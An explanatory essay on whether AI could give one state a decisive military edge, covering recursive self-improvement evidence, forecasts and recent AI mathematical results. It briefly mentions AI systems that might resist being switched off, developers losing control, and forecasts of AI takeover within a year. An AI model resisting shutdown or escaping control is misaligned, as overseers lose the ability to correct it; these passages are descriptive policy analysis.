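# Is AI close to giving one state a decisive military advantage?

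## What would it mean for AI to give one state a decisive edge?

A state would have a decisive military advantage from artificial intelligence (AI) if its lead in AI were large enough for it to defeat or coerce every rival. The argument is that weapons come from research, and AI systems now do a growing share of research. A state whose AI outperformed the best human scientists and engineers could therefore develop in a few years what would take its rivals decades, and could act before they caught up. In the strongest version of the claim, the leader also keeps its position permanently because it can stop anyone else from building an equal system.

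Specialists disagree on whether such a lead is possible, but parts of the American government and AI industry treat it as the prize in a race with China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects some of their statements. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to get there first. President Donald Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

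### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, "decisive strategic advantage", in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's term requires a lead large enough for "complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that year in an online reading group on the book (KatjaGrace, *Superintelligence 7*, 2014). Christiano pointed out that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries even if it became 1,000 times more productive. Christiano thought only a very fast change that surprised most of the world could plausibly lead to dominance. The objection is weaker for states, because the United States or China starts with a large share of the world's output and needs a far smaller increase in productivity.

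In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could equal the advantage that the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the Gulf War of 1991. The two sides had roughly similar numbers of troops and tanks, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He argues that if AI progress turned explosive, "a lead of mere months could be decisive", and the leading state could probably destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival used them.

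The Gulf War figures show what a technological gap does once an army has fielded the equipment and trained with it. They don't show how quickly a laboratory lead turns into such equipment. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner concedes that unknown frictions could slow things down, but argues that a decisive advantage doesn't require "godlike advances".

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this family of views the dominance doctrine. It lists Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, among the doctrine's sources, because he has written that a temporary lead might become a durable one. The doctrine assumes that whoever builds the system stays in control of it. People who reject that assumption often agree with the doctrine about the speed and power of AI but expect a catastrophe for everyone, including the winner. A third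 camp expects AI to replace much human work without producing any weapon that lets one state prevail over all the others.

### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that counts as frontier one year may be ordinary the next.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human performance across a wide range of mental tasks, but definitions differ in how much they require. Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organisation that works on American security policy, defines it loosely in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) as AI with human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a much stricter definition, under which AGI must equal the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and pursue complex goals on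 its own over long periods. A model that programs and proves theorems better than anyone, yet plans poorly, might meet Mitre's definition but would fail the stricter one. Two forecasters can therefore agree on what AI will be able to do in 2028 and still disagree on whether AGI will have arrived.

Superintelligence is AI much better than humans at nearly all mental tasks.

A first-mover advantage is a benefit that goes to whoever reaches a capability first and that later arrivals cannot fully recover. It can be quite modest, giving a state something permanent but leaving it far from dominating anybody. For example, if one state reads a rival's secret messages for a year before the rival notices, the rival can change its codes but can never make that year's messages secret again.

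A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to get its way against all rivals and to keep that position. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) require the holder to get its preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to sustain the position indefinitely, and they think it "not at all clear" that this will be possible. The advantage also depends on what everyone else has. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

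The hardest obstacle to a decisive advantage is a rival's second-strike capability, which means that enough of its nuclear forces can survive an attack to retaliate with devastating effect. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment gave the example of Russia in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and American conventional forces are far superior, yet the United States cannot push Russia very far on anything Russia cares about deeply, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear war. To remove that limit, a state would have to destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or build missile defences good enough to make retaliation futile. A lead in AI that achieves none of these may bring wealth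 and battlefield success, but a nuclear-armed rival could still refuse the leading state's demands.

### RAND's five problems

In February 2025, Mitre and a RAND colleague, Joel Predd, published a list of five ways AGI could create problems for national security, and Mitre presented it to a Senate subcommittee that March.

1. **Wonder weapons.** AGI might suddenly produce a capability that by itself upsets the military balance.
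2. **Systemic shifts.** AGI might change the sources of national power more broadly, and with them the global balance.
3. **Empowered nonexperts.** AGI might coach people without training through the steps of making dangerous weapons, such as virulent malware.
4. **Artificial entities.** AGI might act with enough independence to count as an actor in its own right, possibly one that resists being switched off.
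5. **Instability.** The race to build AGI might itself bring on a war.

In a 2025 talk that the research firm NSI summarised, Mitre warned that progress on one of these problems could make another worse. For example, a state that rushes to develop a wonder weapon because it fears facing one gives its rivals a reason to strike early.

Most arguments about a decisive edge depend on the difference between a wonder weapon and a systemic shift. Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a "splendid first cyber strike", in which an AI finds holes in a rival's networks so well that a single attack leaves the rival unable to retaliate in kind. Mitre asked the senators to imagine a company announcing that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers. If something like this is possible, getting it first matters more than nearly anything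 else, and the other side could lose before it understood that the contest had begun.

A systemic shift has no such moment. AI might, for instance, make finding things easier than hiding them, favour large numbers of cheap weapons over a few precise ones, or reward armies that let junior commanders make decisions. If finding things became easier, an army that relies on concealment would lose some of its value, whoever had invented the sensors. Mitre draws on *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz's 2010 history of military innovation, for the view that the ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than being first to the breakthrough. Rivals have years to watch, copy and adapt, but a state that reorganised its forces and factories around AI much better than the others could still be dominant after 15 years without ever having had a secret weapon.

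The two problems also call for different evidence. One can look for a coming wonder weapon by testing whether a model can do a particular thing, such as break into a hardened network. In the spoken version of the testimony, Mitre urged the government to run such tests and to search for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" by giving military operators AI to use. Signs of a systemic shift lie in procurement, training, industrial capacity and the habits of officers, and a state with the best models may do badly on all of them.

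### Three meanings of "threshold"

People who warn that AI is near a threshold can mean different things. Some mean a level of model ability, such as AGI or the automation of AI research. This kind of threshold does not depend on what rivals have, but it is hard to observe. Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* describes the threshold to AGI as "unknown, potentially unknowable".

Others mean the point at which rivals can no longer respond, which depends on the gap between states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe this gap using numbered capability levels. Advocates of racing seem to imagine some level N at which AI dominates everyone at level N−1 or below, but there may be no such level. AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but give no decisive advantage over one at level 29. In that case, two states could reach AGI, and later superintelligence, a few months apart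 without either ever dominating the other. Conversely, a narrow system well short of AGI could be enough if the rival could not counter it.

It also matters when governments *believe* that a rival has reached one of these thresholds or soon will. Mitre told the senators that perceptions could become as critical as the technology itself. A government that expects to lose its independence may attack while it still can, and Patell and Guest stress that this danger exists even if a decisive advantage is technically impossible. The belief doesn't have to rest on anything a government has done. When DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated a private firm's achievement as an extension of American state power.

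Governments can easily misjudge who is ahead in AI because AI capability is harder to measure than the number of planes or missiles. Rendall and colleagues therefore expect rival governments to reach different conclusions. States that are confident in their own nuclear forces are less likely to panic. Horowitz (2026) tentatively concludes that the more confident nuclear-armed states are in their second-strike capability, the less likely they are to adopt AI in ways that could make a crisis escalate at machine speed.

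### Four links

For AI to give one state a decisive strategic advantage, four things must all happen.

1. **AI solves the problem.** Some problem of great military value that people could not solve, such as tracking every submarine in an ocean, yields to AI.
2. **The solution becomes a usable capability.** An algorithm that picks out a submarine's faint traces needs sensors across millions of square miles of water, and crews and commanders who trust the result. Sceptics whom Rendall and colleagues cite point out that the most brilliant ideas must still pass through procurement and production.
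3. **Rivals cannot counter it.** Submarine fleets can jam sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. The political scientist James Fearon argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures to an attack on nuclear forces.
4. **The lead lasts.** Rivals can copy the leader's work or steal it. On a five-level scale of security, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report, observers generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3, and only level 5 would stop a determined effort by a well-resourced state.

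The claim requires all four links to hold, so it can be unlikely even if each link is likely. As an invented example, if each link has a 70% probability, the probability that all four hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. At 90% per link it is 66%, and at 50% it is 6%.

This multiplication is correct only if each figure is the probability of a link *given that the earlier links have held*:

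P(all four) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × P(4 | 1, 2 and 3)

People usually judge each link by itself instead. If they give each of four links a 70% chance, the chance that all four hold could be anywhere from zero to 70%, depending on how the links are connected.

The four links are connected, most obviously by the speed of AI progress. If AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more (recursive self-improvement), the same acceleration that solves the military problem could also speed up production, outpace countermeasures and widen the lead. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and each link has a 95% chance of holding if progress is fast and a 45% chance if it is slow. Each link still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance that all four hold is 81% in the fast case and 4% in the slow one. That averages to about 43%, compared with 24% if the links were independent.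 Much of the disagreement over a decisive advantage is about whether AI progress will be fast or slow.

Other connections lower the number. A spectacular breakthrough alarms rivals, who steal, sabotage or attack in response, so success at the first link can make the last two less likely to hold. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that explosive progress makes developers more likely to lose control of their AI, in which case no state would hold the advantage.

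The 24% also applies to only one route. A state might try several, such as cyberattack, submarine detection and missile defence, and would need only one to succeed. If three routes were fully independent and each had a 24% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 56%. Real routes share many of the same obstacles, so the actual chance would be lower than 56%, but still higher than for any one route alone.

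The fourth link has no fixed length of time either. Three months is a short lead if the leader needs five years to build a missile shield, but a long one if it can disarm its rivals in a week and then force them to shut down their own AI programmes, which is the last step of the dominance doctrine as Amadori and colleagues describe it.

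## Why do some people expect the advantage to come suddenly?

Most people who expect a sudden advantage think AI could speed up its own development. AI systems can already do a good part of the work of AI researchers, such as writing code, designing experiments and working out why a training run went wrong. If they come to do nearly all of it, each improvement in AI will also improve the systems that develop the next one, and progress will speed up. A state that was a few months ahead when this started would soon be ahead by what used to be years of progress. It could then use its AI for weapons research while its rivals were still automating their AI research.

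### How the loop would work

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) quantify the argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the effort that AI could supply grows far faster. Each year, developers use about 4.5 times more computation in their largest training runs, better algorithms make that computation about three times as effective, and improvements made after training, such as teaching a model to use tools, add roughly another factor of three. This growth has little effect on total research effort while AI does only a small share of the world's research. Once AI contributes as much as people do, the total starts to grow at something like the AI rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

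To show what that would mean, they imagine the technology of the past century arriving ten times faster. The first test of an atomic bomb would then have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, instead of six and a half years. A country that learned of fission on the same day but kept working at the old pace would have barely started by the time the other side had a bomb.

The argument is weaker where research needs heavy equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and fields with slow or expensive experiments to speed up less. Most of the Manhattan Project's money went on plants for enriching uranium and making plutonium, and doing the physics faster would not have sped up the physical work of building them.

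A feedback loop can also die out. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, how AI may speed up AI research without the effect being strong enough to sustain itself, because each discovery makes the next one harder to find. To use invented numbers, suppose AI software becomes twice as efficient in five months. At a constant pace, ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) take 50 months. If each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, all ten take about 22 months, and the last takes only 20 days. If each takes 20% more time, the ten take nearly 11 years. AI does useful research in all three cases, but progress becomes sudden only when each doubling takes less time than the one before.

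### What a six-month lead is worth

Algorithmic efficiency is the performance that developers get out of a given amount of computation. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that it grows about sixfold a year, so that a result which needs six data centres today would need one in a year's time. If two states follow the same path and one is *t* years ahead, the leader's advantage in efficiency is

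6^(s × t)

where *s* is the speed of progress compared with the pace that Ho and colleagues estimated. A six-month lead at that pace is worth 6^0.5, or about 2.4. If progress runs ten times faster, the same six months contain five years' worth of progress, and the lead is worth 6^5, or about 7,800.

| Lead | Estimated pace | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 | 2.4 | 88 |
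| 6 months | 2.4 | 6 | 7,800 |
| 12 months | 6 | 36 | 60 million |

The large numbers depend heavily on the assumed yearly gain. With the threefold yearly gain that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, a six-month lead at ten times the pace gives a 243-fold advantage rather than a 7,800-fold one.

More importantly, the factor measures computation rather than military power. A rival can cancel an advantage of 2.4 by using 2.4 times as many chips. No rival could do that against an advantage of 7,800, but a model built with 7,800 times as much effective computation isn't 7,800 times as able. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that, counting post-training improvements, about ten million times as much effective computation went into GPT-4 as into GPT-2, which was barely coherent. On a logarithmic scale, 7,800 is a little over half of that distance. This is a very large gap in what two models can do, but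 it matters militarily only if the leader's AI can solve some important problem that the rival's can't. If both can design a good enough torpedo, the better model only designs it more cheaply.

The lead in this calculation is also temporary, because the rival is on the same path, six months behind. The rival catches up six months after the leader's progress levels off, unless the leader has used that time to stop it.

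### Does any one step have to be decisive?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that an AI one level more capable than another would not necessarily dominate it, so a state might need to be many levels ahead. They draw some support from Ding and Dafoe's 2023 work on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that states rarely turn such advances into military dominance quickly. Armies also need large numbers of drones and other weapons, and robotics is progressing too slowly to make a sudden surge in supply likely.

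Getting many levels ahead may be hard too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, citing Brundage and Werner (2025), say that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns. The leader then spends more and more on each step, while the follower spends less, partly because it can train its own models on the outputs of the leader's models.

People who expect fast feedback can accept nearly all of this, because they need the steps only to come quickly, not to be decisive individually. If a new level of capability arrives every three months, a six-month lead is two levels, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are probably right that two levels would not be enough for a decisive advantage. If a new level arrives every week, the same lead is 26 levels. A rival's general staff would then see a sudden jump, even though progress inside the leader's laboratory was continuous.

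Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that gains in algorithmic efficiency might escape the diminishing returns that affect computing power and data, with each system finding the improvements that make the next one better. They say a key uncertainty is whether these gains would also soon diminish. They answer that explosive progress makes loss of control more likely. That is a good reason not to want the race, but it doesn't show that a leader who kept control would lack a decisive advantage. Theft seems to me the better objection. A spy who copies the leader's model brings the rival to the same level that day, so the faster each system improves the next, the more a rival gains from a single theft.

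### Chips and experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, sets out a simple model of this, which comes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

Labour here includes the work of people and AI. If a company gets ten times as much labour but no more chips, its software progress becomes about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55). To reach the worked example's tenfold speed on the same chips, it would need about 66 times as much labour, and more as the easy ideas ran out.

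In this equation, enough labour can always make up for a shortage of chips, but that may not be true in practice. If an experiment occupies the whole data centre for a month, even a million brilliant researchers will have to wait a month for the result. They could choose their experiments better, or learn more from small ones, but nobody knows how much that would help.

When AI systems do AI research, a state needs chips both to run those systems and to test their ideas. A state with a clever algorithm but few chips might be the first to use AI to improve AI and still fall behind a rival with more data centres.

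### Has the loop begun?

The evidence comes mostly from the companies themselves, and it conflicts.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal capabilities index had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

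By late November the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor behind its growing capabilities, as reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His remark and the October finding can both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep improving at its old rate. The situation may also have changed within two months. I give the October finding more weight because it rests on measurements, while the later remark came in an interview about the company's success.

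Outsiders have looked most closely at Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data on models, computing power and staffing and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and that growth in training computation did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

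The doubling is uncertain. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential material before publication, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outside readers therefore have to take much on trust, including the finding that no bottleneck was in sight. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

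Anthropic's public account had been more cautious. The risk report it published in August described the speed-up from AI as large but short of a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speed-up, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's figure to estimate how much more. Overall progress comes from both training computation and better algorithms, so if algorithms account for the whole acceleration, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Better algorithms depend in turn on labour and on computing power for experiments. If these matter about equally, researchers must be getting four to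 nine times as much done (the squares of two and three). Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to roughly tenfold, as if researchers lived through ten days for every day that passes outside. If the effect keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

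Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% *longer* on tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) repeated the trial with later tools and found that returning participants were about 18% faster and new recruits about 4% faster, though neither result ruled out zero effect. METR thinks the true speed-up could be much higher, since the programmers and tasks that gained most tended to drop out. It also warns that self-reported speed-ups can be quite unreliable.

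Counting code gives a different estimate. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that this implies researchers are more than twice as productive, if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration AI causes. A company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments, which also speeds up research. Counting this effect cuts AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. In Greenblatt's equation, making software progress 2.5 times as fast takes 5.3 times as much labour if computing power stays the same, but only three times as much if it doubles. So even if the loop is real, it may depend heavily on how fast a company can add chips.

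The acceleration may also be narrow. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found faster improvement on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, which makes it easy to train AI on them. AI research involves a lot of programming, so this improvement is enough to start a loop in which AI speeds up AI research. It is weaker evidence about AI's ability to design a missile defence, because nobody can check the design until somebody has built it.

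In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026). He also described computing power as still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, fewer than outsiders had typically assumed.

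This partly supports the feedback argument. A company can adopt a better algorithm almost at once, but a chip factory takes years to build, so a feedback loop that runs on algorithms can go faster. However, Kaplan's account doesn't establish how much of the progress came from AI and how much from people, and computing power for experiments may still limit both. A lead based on algorithms is also harder for a state to keep, because an algorithm is much easier to steal than a data centre.

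Rivals may not see an acceleration while it is happening. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, and that the speed-up is clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included. Kaplan's charts show three such models, from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The November model scored well above anything Anthropic had released.

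### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of "AGI" or "superintelligence" differ partly because forecasters mean different things by those terms.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses the least demanding definition of AGI. Digg reported in November 2026, in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, that he thinks the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 is better than even, provisionally 65%. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026, in *'It's Soon'*, that Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years.

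Others forecast AI that goes beyond human ability. In November 2026, the American military news site Defense One reported on experts who think superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027 (Croxton 2026, *'I was seriously wrong'*). Several well-known forecasters moved their predictions to earlier dates that month in response to METR's assessment. Paul Christiano, who argued in 2014 that only a very fast change could plausibly lead to dominance, now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collects these updates but warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, and puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

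The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) and got much later dates. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it asked them when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, assuming this happens this century.

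Definitions explain some of this gap, since one occupation where AI lags is enough to delay the institute's milestone, but they can't explain most of it. An AI much better than humans at nearly all mental tasks would beat good professionals in almost every office job, so anyone who expects superintelligence in 2027 must expect something close to the institute's milestone at about the same time. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's assessment, but a few months of news can't explain a difference of 20 years. In an earlier survey, which Gizmodo reported, the institute's experts gave the industry's rapid-progress scenario a 23% chance.

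Everyone involved has interests that could influence their forecasts, though not all in the same direction. Hassabis and Legg work for a company that gains investment and recruits when people believe AGI is near, but they also see models that nobody outside has seen. Anthropic is in the same position and also has an upcoming share sale. Christiano and Mowshowitz want AI development to slow down or pause, and short timelines make that case more urgent. The institute's panel includes industry professionals, but as a group it has less to gain from an early date and less access to unreleased models.

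Track records don't settle the matter either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quoted Hassabis in 2025 as saying that human-level AI was "probably three to five years away", or about 2028 to 2030, so the latest forecast is consistent with the old one. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has changed his forecasts more. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that he pushed back his date for superintelligence in January 2026, but by November his team had brought its timelines sharply forward again. Greenblatt's forecast was too low, as he expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well short of METR's central estimate. People who follow the field full-time have recently been wrong in both directions, sometimes within a single year.

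Knowing when AGI will arrive would not tell us whether one state will gain a sudden military advantage, because that also depends on how fast AI improves afterward. If AGI arrived in 2028 and progress continued at its present pace, rivals a few months behind might always be able to catch up. The advantage could still come suddenly if AGI arrived in 2047 and set off a fast loop of AI improving AI.

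## How fast are AI models improving on hard problems?

People who doubt that AI will give anyone a sudden advantage often claim both that AI models can't solve truly hard problems and that they improve gradually. Either claim could be true without the other. If models can't solve problems that have defeated the best people in a field, the argument for a decisive advantage fails at its first premise. If they can, but improve gradually, one state may still reach that capability first, though its rivals should have warning and will probably be close behind.

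### Who doubted, and what they expected

By the end of 2025, AI systems were solving problems meant only for top human experts. Until recently, there were good reasons to think that hard problems were out of reach. High-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. When Epoch launched a set of research-level problems that November, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, expected AI to need at least several years to solve them.

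In March 2025, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet at three-to-one odds that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers on its own that were as good as the best papers of 2025, at a comparable cost. In a later interview with Epoch AI, he considered the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, a good baseline for what AI could solve, and thought AI's abilities might stay uneven for a long time. In early 2026, he wrote that he now expected to lose the bet.

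Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming" when OpenAI released it in August 2025. He argued, much as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do, that making models bigger was bringing smaller and smaller gains.

Paul Christiano has long argued that AI will improve in small steps but fast, and even he underestimated the pace. In 2022 he put the chance that an AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025 at 8%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold standard in July 2025 (djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026).

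### From contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis

AI's early contributions to research mathematics were modest. By May 2025, Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues had tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 problems and matched it for 36. Gómez-Serrano said an expert might have got any one of these results in a few months.

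A year later the results were much stronger. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem from 1946. The Decoder reports that human researchers adapted the technique within a week to disprove another major conjecture. Fortune (2026) reported that in July Anthropic's Claude settled the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. In August OpenAI published ten more results, which it said cost roughly $2,000 in total to find (thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*).

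The Navier–Stokes result in September was much more expensive. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company started work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the institute's prize problems. It gave groups of AI agents (copies of a model that can run code and send each other messages) different versions of the question. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can blow up.

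Nearly 100 agents first settled a related question about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other prize problems, showed them that result, and shared each group's most useful ideas with the others. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. About 88 hours after the first agents started, it had a proof that a vortex can spiral inward and stretch, speeding up without limit, while a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

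People therefore chose the problem and steered the search. How much else they contributed is in dispute. The rumours concerned unpublished work by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge on a similar problem. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work, but it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. In November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a stronger result, in which the fluid blows up without any outside force.

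Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 hours to translate the September proof into Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules of logic. People still have to check that the theorem written in Lean is the one they wanted to prove.

On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture in the theory of computation since the late 1970s. The conjecture compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with rows *a, b* and *c, d*, the determinant is *ad − bc* and the permanent is *ad + bc*. A grid with 20 rows gives about 2.4 × 10^18 such products, but the minus signs allow a shortcut that finds the determinant in a few thousand operations. The proofs establish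 that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it must grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. The quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs have versions in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called the theorem the year's most important result in computational complexity so far. Since the two companies released their proofs on the same day, neither can have been far ahead on this problem.

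The most famous result came three days earlier. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the "nontrivial" zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spaced. An unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove it during the summer, though Anthropic said the model had raised the proven share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. About three months later, Alpöge released a full proof that he had found with Claude.

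Alpöge had worked with Claude for months. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how he guided the search from a simpler setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. According to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), there is no paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

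Nobody could check such a proof by reading it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains why specialists accepted it within a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same output. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

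### Fifty physics problems

AI agents working alone have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, but they have become extremely good at its calculations. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists, with answers that nobody could guess or look up. The specialists often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed its conditions, for example by moving a calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. That problem took one of the original paper's authors about a day. An AI agent had to find the paper, adapt its equations and write a program to solve them, without any hints.

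GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 answers right, at an average cost of less than $3 per answer. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 got 46 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash got 34. Two open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, got 27 and 21. In several other cases where Astra at first seemed wrong, the specialists found the error in their own solution. Astra still solved 46 problems without web access, which suggests that it had memorised much of the literature.

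Chandra and colleagues ran each test only once. Some contributors had used AI tools when solving their own problems, so answers could have leaked to AI companies. Neither limitation is likely to explain a score of 49.

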